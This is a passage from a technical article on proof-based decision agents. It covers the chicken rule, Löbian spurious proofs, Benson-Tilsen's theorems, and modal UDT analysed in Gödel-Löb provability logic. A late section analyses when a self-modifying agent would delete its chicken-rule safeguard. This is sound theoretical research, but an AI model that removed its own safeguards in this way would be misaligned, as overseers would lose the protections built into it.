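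If a dominates b, the Löbian argument from the five-and-ten problem applies. If PA proved that the agent does not take b, the agent would record a lower number for b than for a, and so would not take b. The agent therefore never takes b, whatever utility b would yield.

Benson-Tilsen determines what the agent does by comparing actions in pairs. Action a defeats b if a dominates b, or if a yields more utility than b and b does not dominate a. The agent's tie-breaking rule settles any ties. He proves that exactly one action defeats all the others, and that the agent takes it. Because the defeat relation is transitive, one can find this action in a single pass, keeping the winner of each comparison.

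An agent chooses among three bills worth $5, $10 and $20. If its lists for them begin with 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the $5 bill dominates the other two, and the agent takes it. If the lists begin with 1, 2 and 0, it takes the $10 bill, and if they begin with 0, 1 and 2, it takes the $20 bill. When every list begins below all the true payoffs, dominance depends only on the first entries, so the agent takes the bill whose list begins with the highest number, regardless of what the bills are worth.

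Now suppose that every list begins with ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than any number. No true payoff is higher than ∞, so no action dominates another. Each action then defeats exactly those with lower payoffs, and the agent takes the best one. Starting the lists at ∞ builds the chicken rule into the search order, and it works for the same reason. If PA disproved an action, the agent would record ∞ for it and then take some action marked ∞, which PA had disproved. Because PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA disproves no action and the agent records only true payoffs.

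Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other search order is safe for a programmer who knows which actions and payoffs are possible but not which action yields which payoff. Suppose that payoffs can be arbitrarily large and that some list begins with a finite number. Let b be the action whose list begins lowest. If another action a yields more than that first number, a dominates b and the agent never takes b, even though b might yield more than a. The only way to rule this out is to begin every list with ∞. If there is a highest possible payoff, beginning every list with it also works.

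The result covers a narrow family of agents. A different program might use the oracle's answers more cleverly and avoid the problem without playing chicken.

### A theorem about all agents with this oracle

In November 2014, Benson-Tilsen proved a more general theorem, which he said made the earlier paper obsolete. It covers any program that chooses from a finite set of actions and gets information about U only by asking the oracle whether PA proves sentences of the form A() = a → U() = u.

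He calls a universe transparent if, for every action a, PA proves at least one implication of this form. In a transparent universe, if PA does not disprove an action, the oracle confirms exactly one payoff for it. If PA does disprove the action, the oracle confirms every payoff, so the agent learns only that the action is disproved. We can call such an action blank.

A halting agent returns an action for every combination of blanks and payoffs compatible with U, including combinations that the oracle never reports. To compute what such an agent does, we start with every action blank and find which one the agent would take. We then fill in that action's payoff and find which action the agent would take now. We repeat this until the agent picks an action whose payoff is already filled in. The theorem states that the agent really takes this action, and that PA disproves that it takes any of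 the actions still blank.

The agent from the five-and-ten problem has lists that begin with 1 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. With both actions blank, it records 1 and 0 and takes the $5. With the payoff of the $5 bill filled in, it records 5 and 0 and still takes the $5. The procedure then stops, leaving the $10 bill blank. An agent that plays chicken and tests the $5 bill first also begins by taking the $5, because that action is blank. Once its payoff is filled in, only the $10 bill is blank, so the agent takes that. With both payoffs filled in, it compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10, and the procedure stops with nothing left blank.

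The proof uses Löb's theorem repeatedly, but the simplest case shows the idea. Suppose the agent takes *a* both when every payoff is blank and when only the payoff of *a* is filled in. If PA proves that the agent takes *a*, then it also proves that the agent takes no other action, so the payoffs of the other actions are blank. The payoff of *a* is either blank or filled in, and the agent takes *a* in both cases. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes *a*.

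The uniqueness result has a short proof. Suppose some halting agent gets the best available payoff in every universe that looks up the agent's action in a table of payoffs, where the payoffs have no upper limit. If the procedure stopped with an action still blank, the agent's choice would not depend on that action's entry in the table. Raising that entry above all the others would not change the choice, so the agent would miss the best payoff. The agent must therefore keep picking blank actions until none are left, then take the action with the highest payoff. Picking a blank action means taking an action that PA disproves, so any such agent plays chicken against every action.

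The agent must always test the same action first, but its choice of what to test next may depend on the payoffs it has already seen. The theorem constrains how the agent would respond to the oracle, not how its code is written. The agent whose lists begin with ∞ satisfies this constraint without a separate chicken step, and the versions of the agent in provability logic also contain the rule only implicitly.

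The requirement that payoffs have no upper limit matters because an agent that knows the highest possible payoff can take the first action it proves will yield that payoff, without considering the others. PA may then prove that the agent doesn't take the other actions, but this doesn't lower the agent's payoff.

Benson-Tilsen left open whether the halting condition is too strict. Some agent might run forever on combinations of blanks and payoffs that never occur, and still do well in every simple universe. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that study U's code in other ways. If U is a lookup table, for example, an agent could just read it.

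The more serious restriction is transparency. It doesn't weaken the uniqueness result, since an agent that fails in lookup-table universes has failed regardless of what it does elsewhere. But the method for computing an agent's action doesn't carry over to universes that contain other agents with provability oracles, which Benson-Tilsen considered the most interesting. If PA were inconsistent, the other agent's oracle would answer yes to every question. PA can't prove its own consistency, so in general it can't prove how the other agent will respond or what utility any action yields.

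### Sabotaged self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying, although his results support it. In the 2014 paper he objects that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It chooses well only because its proof system can't prove which action it will take, whereas one would expect more self-knowledge to improve an agent's choices. Nesov's distinction between conditional and unconditional predictions makes this loss of self-knowledge look smaller, since PA can still prove what each action leads to, but the loss still matters for an agent that plans around its own future choices.

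He also asked whether the rule is reflectively consistent, meaning whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep it. An agent inspecting its own program might see step 1 as dead code. The argument for keeping it depends on S being sound, which an agent that reasons only in S can't prove. Such an agent can't even prove that it will take the better bill with the rule in place.

Benson-Tilsen took his results as weak evidence that this handicap may be unavoidable for logically omniscient agents, which immediately know everything that follows from their beliefs. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty, in which an agent can be unsure of statements it could in principle prove, would offer a better way to reason about a program doing something other than what it does. Probabilities alone don't remove the difficulty, because the agent may have to calculate the expected payoff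 of an action to which it assigns probability zero.

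## Translating the agent into provability logic

So far, we have gone through each agent's code to work out what PA can prove about it. But the agent's action depended only on which implications it asked the oracle about, in what order, and what it did with the answers. Provability logic, which adds one operator to propositional logic, can express all of this, and it lets us replace a Löbian argument with a small table. The agent also no longer needs the chicken rule as a separate step, although it still behaves as the rule requires.

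### Gödel-Löb logic

The formulas of Gödel-Löb logic (GL) consist of variables, the usual connectives and the operator □. We turn a formula into a sentence of arithmetic by replacing each variable with a sentence and reading □ as "PA proves". A closed formula has no variables, so it stands for one sentence. For example, □□⊥ is the claim that PA proves its own inconsistency.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, GL has all the tautologies of propositional logic as axioms, plus two more for all formulas φ and ψ:

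□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

GL has two rules. The first derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and the second derives □φ from φ. Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is Löb's theorem stated as something PA itself can prove. Adding □φ → φ as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. It would give □⊥ → ⊥, the second rule would then give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow by the first rule.

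In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that the formula can stand for. *A primer on provability logic*, a tutorial for people working on these agents, therefore says that readers needn't memorise GL's axioms, because they can show that GL proves something by arguing that PA proves it.

An agent that reasons about itself gives rise to an equation of the form p ↔ φ(p), where p is a statement about what the agent does. Such equations can have many solutions or none. Every sentence solves p ↔ p, and no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p. GL excludes both cases with one condition. A formula is modalized in p if p occurs in it only inside □, so that the formula refers to p only through what is provable. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem in 1975. If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ that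 doesn't contain p, such that GL proves

ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

The solution is also unique, because GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent. For instance, Gödel's sentence G and ¬□⊥ both solve p ↔ ¬□p, so G is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Most proofs of the theorem include an algorithm for finding ψ.

The solution needed here is a statement about a program, such as "A() = 1", which is a long sentence of arithmetic, not a formula of GL. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studies programs that read each other's source code, extends uniqueness to such sentences. If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic solve the same modalized equation, it proves that they are equivalent. Two agents written in different programming languages, or with different codings of proofs as numbers, therefore take the same action if they satisfy the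 same equation.

### From a program to a formula

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to find the equation for a given program. Its example has two actions and two payoffs:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5

def A():
    if provable("A() == 1 implies U() == 10"): return 1
    if provable("A() == 2 implies U() == 10"): return 2
    return 2
```

The agent returns 2 whether or not the second check succeeds, so it returns 1 exactly when the first check succeeds. Let a stand for "A() = 1" and o for "U() = 10". Arithmetic can express what a program with an oracle returns, and PA can prove two equivalences just from the code:

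a ↔ □(a → o)

o ↔ a

PA can prove the first equivalence without any assumption about the oracle's answer. Substituting the second into the first gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a because it is a tautology, so the solution is a = ⊤. The agent returns 1 and gets 10.

Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, takes the equation A ↔ □(A → O) as the simplest possible agent. (The post has a 2017 date, but others were already building on it in 2014.) A is true if PA proves that its truth implies the desired outcome O, and is otherwise false. He solves the equation for four choices of O:

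| O | Equation for A | Solution | Is A true? | Is O true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | A ↔ □⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | no |
| A | A ↔ □⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬A | A ↔ □¬A | □⊥ | no | yes |

To check the solution □⊥, we must show that □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left side implies the right because an inconsistent PA proves everything. The right side implies the left by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself. Because PA is consistent, □⊥ is false.

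O is true in every case except the one where it is false by definition. In the last case the agent gets O by default, since it never looks for a proof that not taking the action leads to O. The agent's equation in the second case, A ↔ □¬A, is the chicken rule. When O is impossible, "A implies O" is equivalent to "not A", so an agent looking for a proof that its action achieves O is looking for a proof that it will not take the action.

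Slepnev called the dependence of O on A "logical causality". Demski objected in the comments that the name is too broad, because it suggests the method can answer questions like "what if π were 3?". The method only covers what would follow from the agent's own actions.

### Decision theories and decision problems

In another comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein pointed out that GL lets one define both a decision theory and a decision problem precisely. Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with the outcomes numbered from best to worst.

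A modal decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ, one for each outcome. Their variables a₁, …, aₘ stand for the agent's actions and may occur anywhere. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ, one for each action. Their variables u₁, …, uₙ stand for the outcomes and may occur only inside □. A later version of the definitions also requires GL to prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, so that the agent takes one action and gets one outcome.

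A universe can run the agent it contains. The program for Newcomb's problem, for example, calls A and uses the answer, so A appears outside □ in the definition of U. The agent can't run the universe and can only reason about U's text, so U appears inside □ in the definition of A.

The same restriction prevents contradictory equations. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when the agent acts, u ↔ a, and the agent acts exactly when the outcome does not occur, a ↔ ¬u. Then a ↔ ¬a, which has no solution. A modal decision theory can only contain a formula like a ↔ ¬□u, which means that the agent acts unless PA proves that the outcome occurs. This gives a ↔ ¬□a, the equation for Gödel's sentence. Its solution is ¬□⊥, so this agent acts.

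To find out what a theory does on a problem, substitute the problem's formulas for the variables in the theory. The actions must then satisfy

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ)) for every action i.

Every formula substituted into Tᵢ appears inside a □, so the right-hand sides are modalized whatever the problem. The fixed point theorem also holds for systems of equations, so a solution exists and is unique up to provable equivalence. Every modal decision theory therefore takes a definite action on every modal decision problem with the same numbers of actions and outcomes, and substituting that action into the problem's formulas gives the outcome.

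### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is one such decision theory. As a program with an oracle, it consists of two nested loops:

```
def A():
    for outcome in outcomes:        # from best to worst
        for action in actions:      # in a fixed order
            if provable("A() == action implies U() == outcome"):
                return action
    return default
```

The agent first checks whether any action provably leads to the best outcome, then whether any provably leads to the second best, and so on. As soon as a check succeeds, it takes that action. If every check fails, it takes the default action. The agent needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not numerical payoffs.

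Let Aᵢ mean "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ mean "outcome j occurs". For any action other than the default, the loops become

Aᵢ ↔ ⋁ⱼ [ □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) ∧ ⋀ ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) ],

where the second conjunction covers all pairs of an action k and an outcome l that the agent checks before reaching the pair (i, j). In words, the agent takes action i if one of the checks on i succeeds and every earlier check fails. For the default action, the formula has one more alternative, which is that all the checks fail. Every Uⱼ is inside a □, so this is a modal decision theory.

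Slepnev wrote out the smallest case, where the agent chooses whether to make a true and wants o to be true:

a ↔ □(a → o) ∨ (□(a → ¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a → o)).

The agent makes a true if that provably achieves o, or if a provably fails to achieve o and PA doesn't prove that ¬a would do better. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes a mechanical way to get such a formula for any program of this kind. The method is to list every combination of answers from the oracle, run the program on each, and join with "or" the combinations that lead to the action in question. Two actions and three outcomes give six checks and so 64 combinations, which makes the ordered formula above much more practical.

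Unlike Slepnev's 2011 agent, modal UDT can act after a single successful check, even if it has found nothing about the other actions, and it has no explicit chicken step.

### Evaluating a formula level by level

We can find out whether a closed formula is true by evaluating it at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual at each level, and □φ holds at a level when φ holds at every lower level. No level is below 0, so every formula of the form □φ holds there.

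| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |

The first and last rows agree at every level, which confirms the solution for the second and fourth of Slepnev's cases.

The method comes from the possible-worlds semantics for GL. A model is a set of worlds, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite model in which accessibility is transitive and no world is accessible from itself. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, define the rank of a world as the length of the longest chain of accessible worlds starting from it. A world of rank n has access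 to worlds of every rank below n and no others, so the value of a closed formula at a world depends only on the rank. For closed formulas, a single sequence of levels can therefore replace all the models. Formulas with variables generally need models that branch, because variables can have different values at two worlds of the same rank.

GL, and therefore PA, proves a closed formula exactly when it holds at every level. The formula is true if it holds at all sufficiently high levels. To see why, consider a formula □φ. If PA proves φ, then □φ is true, and both φ and □φ hold at every level. If PA doesn't prove φ, then □φ is false, φ fails at some level, and □φ fails at every level above that one. So □φ has its true value at all sufficiently high levels, and so does any combination of such formulas.

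The low levels describe situations in which PA is defective. At level 0, □⊥ holds, which means PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. These situations are not real, but PA can't disprove them, so they affect what it can prove.

The levels also make fixed points easy to compute. In a modalized equation, the solution's value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels, so we can start at level 0 and work upwards. As we do, a formula □φ can change its value only once, from true to false, and if nothing changes from one level to the next, nothing will change later. So if the equations contain k different □-formulas, the values are final by level k.

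Demski and Garrabrant's agent from the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0. The first claim is provable from U's code. Since a payoff of 0 never occurs, the second means that the agent doesn't take the $10, and so takes the $5. If a stands for "the agent takes the $5", the equation is a ↔ □a. At level 0, a is true. It is true at level 1 because it was true at level 0, and so on for every level. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, which is the Löbian trap.

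### Newcomb's problem with an impossible best outcome

The program for Newcomb's problem can pay only $1,000,000 or $1,000. Suppose we nevertheless put $1,001,000 at the top of modal UDT's list, as the payoff for taking both boxes when the closed one is full. With a₁ for one-boxing, the decision problem is

U = 1,001,000 : ⊥

U = 1,000,000 : a₁

U = 1,000 : ¬a₁.

The agent checks one-boxing (1) before two-boxing (2). Its first three checks are:

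1. Does PA prove A = 1 → U = 1,001,000? The right side is ⊥, so this is □(A ≠ 1). If it succeeds, one-box.
2. Does PA prove A = 2 → U = 1,001,000? This is □(A ≠ 2). If it succeeds, two-box.
3. Does PA prove A = 1 → U = 1,000,000? The right side is A = 1, so this always succeeds. One-box.

The first two checks are the chicken rule, although no one added it to the program explicitly. It arises because the agent begins by searching for a proof that an action leads to an impossible outcome, and PA can prove this only if it proves that the agent doesn't take that action.

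| Level | □(A ≠ 1) | □(A ≠ 2) | Check that succeeds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | first | one-box |
| 1 | false | true | second | two-box |
| 2 | false | false | third | one-box |
| 3 and above | false | false | third | one-box |

At level 0 every □-formula holds, so the first check succeeds and the agent one-boxes. At level 1 the first check fails, because the agent one-boxes at level 0. The second succeeds, because the agent doesn't two-box at level 0, so at level 1 it two-boxes. By level 2 the agent has taken each action at some lower level, so the first two checks fail and it goes on to the third. Its action is the same at every level from level 2 up, so the agent really does one-box and gets the million.

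According to the table, the agent one-boxes if and only if □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. PA can't prove this formula because it fails at level 1, and PA can't refute it because it holds at every other level. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent removes only level 0, so it isn't enough to prove that the agent one-boxes. Adding ¬□□⊥, the statement that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, removes levels 0 and 1, which is enough. More generally, any closed formula can be proved or refuted once we assume ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n, where □ⁿ means n boxes in a row. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses this fact.

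The order in which the agent checks the actions changes the table but not the result. If the agent checks two-boxing first, it two-boxes at level 0 and one-boxes from level 1 on. With m actions and an impossible outcome at the top of its list of outcomes, the agent takes the first action at level 0, the second at level 1, and so on until it has taken each once. So PA can't disprove any of the actions, and from level m on the agent chooses based on the outcomes further down its list.

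### Harmless spurious proofs

If we remove the impossible $1,001,000 from the list, the agent first checks whether one-boxing provably yields $1,000,000. This check succeeds at every level, so PA proves that the agent one-boxes. PA therefore proves A ≠ 2, and hence A = 2 → U = 1,000,000, which is a spurious proof that two-boxing would yield $1,000,000. This proof doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the agent has already one-boxed.

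Slepnev originally wrote that his agent makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein corrected this with an example like the one above, using actions worth 5 and 10 and an agent that checks the better one first. He wrote that the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed, and his post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a worse outcome. He leaves the proof to the reader.

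Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action i. Then PA also proves that taking i leads to every outcome, including the best one, at the top of the list. The agent checks that outcome against every action before it considers any other outcome, so it must find a proof for i or for an earlier action, and it takes that action. If PA is sound, the implication the agent proved is true, so the best outcome occurs. Therefore, if the agent doesn't get the best outcome on its list, PA didn't disprove any of its actions, and none of the agent's proofs was spurious in this sense.

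This argument holds for every decision problem, because no step relies on how the outcome depends on the action. But it doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an agent with no spurious proofs may also have too few genuine ones, in which case it takes its default action.

### Is the chicken rule still needed?

Slepnev remarked under his post that the chicken rule was gone and he could no longer remember why anyone had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent searches for only one payoff for each action, so without the rule it might record a spurious low one. Modal UDT can't make this mistake because it checks the best outcome first, and any action it can prove it won't take passes that test. Demski described the same mechanism in the comments, and Fallenstein said he had learned of this implicit way of playing chicken from Will Sawin.

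Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way for simple agents to guarantee the best result. This does not contradict Slepnev, who was discussing a line in the program, because Benson-Tilsen's results concern how an agent responds to the oracle. Modal UDT has no line that tests whether PA disproves an action, yet whenever the top outcome is out of reach, it responds to such a disproof exactly as the rule requires. Its descending search has the same effect as Benson-Tilsen's lists that begin with the highest possible payoff. When some action provably achieves the top outcome, modal UDT need not play chicken. Benson-Tilsen's uniqueness theorem allows this exception for agents whose payoffs have an upper limit.

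*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* treats the version with an explicit chicken step and the version with the descending search as two forms of modal UDT, and reports that its optimality theorem holds for both. The descending search is shorter to write down and, unlike step 1 of the 2011 agent, doesn't look like dead code. But its protection depends on the order of the loops, so a programmer who reversed the outer loop to start with the worst outcome would remove the chicken rule without deleting an explicit step.

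### Software and computer-checked proofs

The original agents need an oracle, but GL is decidable, so an ordinary computer can work out what modal UDT does on any modal decision problem. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time. The hard cases involve formulas with variables. Once an agent and a problem are fixed, no variables remain, and the computation by levels is fast.

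Barasz and colleagues checked their results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* with a program of this kind, which two of them wrote. An extension from February 2015 adds modal UDT in a few lines of Haskell, with the same two loops over outcomes and actions. The extension soon helped find a mistake in a proof worked out on a whiteboard, because its answer for a variant of Newcomb's problem disagreed with the proof.

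Logicians have also checked much of the underlying theory with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, verified that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in all the appropriate possible-worlds models. They also built a tool that takes a formula and either proves it in GL or returns a model in which it fails. One could use it to confirm that □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥ solves the equation for Newcomb's problem.

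The link between GL and arithmetic took longer. Saitou and Noguchi completed Gödel's two incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Lean in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem in April 2025. They know of no earlier computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. Their 2026 paper also includes the fixed point theorem with uniqueness, so a computer has now checked the main logical results that the translation relies on. Their version can compute fixed points, but the user has to enter the derivations by hand. The table of levels is still a much easier way to find out what a particular agent does.

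## What must be assumed about the proof system

The proof that the agent one-boxes assumed that S is sound, but most of it works with weaker assumptions. A series of consistency assumptions, one for each action, is enough to keep the chicken rule from making the agent return an action. S then proves at most one payoff for each action. The proof needs soundness only to ensure that the payoffs S proves are the real ones.

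### One consistency assumption for each action

Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2, and S proves A() ≠ 1. The first check succeeds, so the agent returns 1. S can verify its own proof of A() ≠ 1 and can prove from the agent's code that such a proof makes the agent return 1. S therefore also proves A() = 1, so it is inconsistent. If S is consistent, the rule never fires on the first action checked. The argument comes from the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where its author added that it generalises to the second action.

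A reader found a gap when trying to write out the generalisation. Suppose S proves A() ≠ 2. The agent returns 2 only if its first check fails, and a consistent S can't prove that this check fails. Let Con(S) be the sentence that S is consistent, and let S + Con(S) be S with that sentence as an added axiom. By the argument for the first action, S + Con(S) proves that the first check fails. It also proves that the second check succeeds, so it proves A() = 2. But S already proves A() ≠ 2, so S + Con(S) is inconsistent.

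The rule therefore can't fire on the second action if S + Con(S) is consistent. This is a stronger assumption than the consistency of S, because a consistent system can prove the false sentence that it is inconsistent. The reader also showed that the assumption can't be weakened, because the agent takes the second action if S is consistent but S + Con(S) is not.

The pattern continues with more than two actions. Read □ as "S proves". Then Con(S) is ¬□⊥, and the consistency of S + Con(S) is ¬□□⊥, because adding Con(S) produces a contradiction exactly when S proves □⊥. Suppose S proves that if the rule fires on one of the first k − 1 actions, then □ᵏ⁻¹⊥ is true. If S also proves A() ≠ k, then S + ¬□ᵏ⁻¹⊥ proves that the first k − 1 checks fail and the next one succeeds. It therefore proves A() = k and is inconsistent, so S proves □ᵏ⁻¹⊥, which is what □ᵏ⊥ means. By induction, with m actions,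 the rule never fires if □ᵐ⊥ is false.

For an agent with at least three actions, the possibilities are:

| Condition on S | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| □⊥ is true | takes the first action it checks |
| □□⊥ is true but □⊥ is false | takes the second |
| □□□⊥ is true but □□⊥ is false | takes the third |
| □ᵐ⊥ is false | goes on to compare payoffs |

The first three rows match levels 0, 1 and 2 in the evaluation of GL formulas. A sound S always belongs in the last row. It does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. It therefore does not prove □⊥ either, and so on.

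In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) writes out the two-action case in full, with the agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program. Assuming only that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, Nisan proves that the agent takes the better action when each action has a fixed payoff.

The abnormal cases still matter to the proofs, because PA can't rule them out. In Nisan's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players use the same formula, with an index that specifies whose payoff counts. To cooperate, each needs a proof in PA that their moves match. If PA is inconsistent, the rule makes both defect. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, the rule makes both cooperate. Otherwise the rule doesn't determine either player's move, and a separate argument shows that they make the same move. PA can carry out this argument by cases, so it proves that the moves match. If PA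 + Con(PA) is in fact consistent, both players cooperate because of that proof.

### A consistent system with a false axiom

If S were the consistent but unsound system from earlier, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, an agent that used it would behave very strangely. A reader mentioned this system under Slepnev's post as a logical curiosity.

S contains PA, so it proves that S is inconsistent and that S therefore proves every sentence. From this, S proves that the agent's first check succeeds and that the agent takes the first action and not the second. But the oracle reports what S actually proves. Since S is consistent, it doesn't prove that the agent avoids the first action, so the first check fails. S does prove that the agent doesn't take the second action, so the second check succeeds and the agent takes the second action.

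In Newcomb's problem, an agent that checks one-boxing first will therefore two-box. The predictor runs the same program, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that checks two-boxing first will one-box and get $1,000,000. The payoffs don't affect either choice, because the agent never reaches the step that compares them.

Some false axioms do less damage. If we replace the axiom with the weaker but also false one that PA *proves* its own inconsistency, an agent with two actions passes both of the chicken rule's checks and one-boxes for the usual reason. With three or more actions, the rule fires on the third.

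Other false axioms never trigger the rule but still lead to bad choices. Let S be PA plus "ZFC is inconsistent", and assume that ZFC is consistent. Then □ᵏ⊥ is false for every k. (If it were true for some k, PA plus some assumption of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ about PA would prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves every such assumption, so it would prove its own consistency.) An agent that uses S does well in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs have nothing to do with set theory. But suppose action 1 pays $10 if ZFC is inconsistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always pays $5. S proves that action 1 pays $10, so the agent takes it and gets nothing. S proves exactly one payoff for each action, as the chicken rule is meant to ensure, but the payoff it proves for action 1 is wrong.

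### How the system describes the oracle

These arguments also assume that S describes the oracle correctly. One reader doubted that this was possible, because a halting oracle that covers programs calling the same oracle would have a circular definition. Slepnev answered that the agent only asks the oracle whether an ordinary search through S's proofs will ever find a proof of some sentence. The sentence may be about a program that calls the oracle, but the search doesn't call it.

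He thought the proof for Newcomb's problem would work even if S's only assumption was that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. That assumption is enough to prove that both calls to A return the same value.

With so little information about the oracle, the consistency of S is enough to keep the rule from firing on any action. S can't rule out any combination of answers, including a "no" to the first check and a "yes" to the second, which would make the agent return 2, so S can't prove A() ≠ 2. This holds even if S includes the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because S can't use it to derive the oracle's answers. But S also can't prove what another agent will do if that depends on whether a particular proof exists. *From halting oracles to modal logic* replaces each call to the oracle with a □, so its method no longer applies.

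### Proofs inside and outside the system

The original argument needs S to be sound only for sentences about the agent's actions, in the form □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, S proves this assumption only if it proves A() ≠ a, which would make the rule fire. So as long as the rule doesn't fire, S can't prove the assumption or what the agent will do.

An observer using a stronger theory, such as ZFC or just PA + ¬□□⊥, can still predict that a PA-based agent one-boxes. If the agent checks two-boxing first, PA + Con(PA) is enough, although this theory doesn't settle why the agent one-boxes. It doesn't rule out that PA proves its own inconsistency, in which case the chicken rule would make the agent one-box.

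The reader who thought that Slepnev's proof undermined itself asked whether a single sound system T could prove that the agent one-boxes for *every* sound S that proves the two payoffs. No T that includes ordinary arithmetic can do this, because T itself could serve as S. T would then prove that the agent using T returns 1 and therefore not 2, and the rule would make that agent return 2. But Slepnev's argument needs only a suitable T for each S, and that T can be stronger than S.

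The chicken rule is triggered only by proofs in S, so a system able to carry out the proof need not be unsound or lack basic arithmetic. The reader, who had concluded otherwise, tried giving up the inference from A() = 1 to A() ≠ 2, which is also unnecessary.

The observer can't safely pass the prediction on to the agent. Another reader raised a similar problem by asking what would happen if the agent watched a copy of itself act in the same situation. Suppose the agent's system is PA plus an axiom p, which states that the agent using this very system will one-box. (The diagonal lemma allows such an axiom.) If the agent checks one-boxing first, its second check is certain to succeed, because p immediately gives a proof that it won't two-box. It therefore one-boxes only if the first check succeeds, which requires PA + p to refute p. That happens exactly when PA refutes p, so

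p ↔ □¬p,

where □ means "PA proves". The solution to this equation is □⊥. The prediction is therefore equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent, and the agent has the same false axiom as in the earlier example. It two-boxes. The prediction was true of the original agent but is false of the agent that has it as an axiom.

Not everyone would accept the stronger theory that the observer uses. In *Logical Akrasia*, Andersen uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to set up a dilemma, and one of its two options is to be agnostic about whether PA is consistent. An observer who chose that option could not conclude that the PA-based agent one-boxes.

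### Would the agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen left open whether an agent that could rewrite its code would delete the chicken rule. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies more generally which properties persist when agents can modify themselves, because an AI system should not be motivated to remove its safeguards. He sketches results for several versions of UDT, but his agents maximise expected utility, so the results don't directly settle the question for an agent that searches for proofs.

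Whether an agent that can edit its own code keeps the chicken rule depends on what it must prove before making a change. Suppose it deletes code only if it can prove that the code never runs. If it reasons in S, it keeps the rule, because S can't prove that the rule never fires. If it reasons in ZFC and its decisions use PA, it can prove that the rule never fires, so it deletes the rule, and the edited agent may then take the $5. ZFC can prove this too, so the agent could avoid the mistake by working out what the edited program would do.

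Suppose instead that the agent chooses a successor by comparing provable payoffs. One candidate has the chicken rule and the other doesn't, both use S, and the successor will face the five-and-ten problem. S can't prove that the candidate with the rule takes the $10. It can prove what the candidate without the rule does, at least for the agents with fixed search orders, because the Löbian argument that determines their choice is a proof in S.

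If the search order favours the $10, the agent can prove that deleting the rule pays $10, but it has no comparable proof for keeping it. If the order favours the $5, the agent can prove that deleting the rule pays $5 and that keeping it pays at least $5. Slepnev's 2011 agent would give up in both cases, because it cannot prove an exact payoff for keeping the rule. An agent that compared guaranteed minimums would delete the rule in the first case and be indifferent in the second.

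The agent can justify keeping the rule if its successor uses a weaker system. For example, an agent that reasons in PA + ¬□□⊥ can prove that a successor that uses PA and keeps the rule will take the $10. But that successor can't give the same justification for another successor that uses PA, so the next one would need a still weaker system. If the first agent uses PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ for some large n, each successor can use a smaller n, but n can decrease only finitely many times.

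## What modal UDT provably achieves

Benson-Tilsen's theorems apply when PA can prove which outcome each action leads to. In November 2014, Fallenstein proved a result that also covers problems where PA can't prove this. For every problem in which the outcome provably depends only on the action, there is a true axiom that can be added to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get. But no single axiom works for all these problems, because every modal decision theory does worse than some trivial agent on at least one of them.

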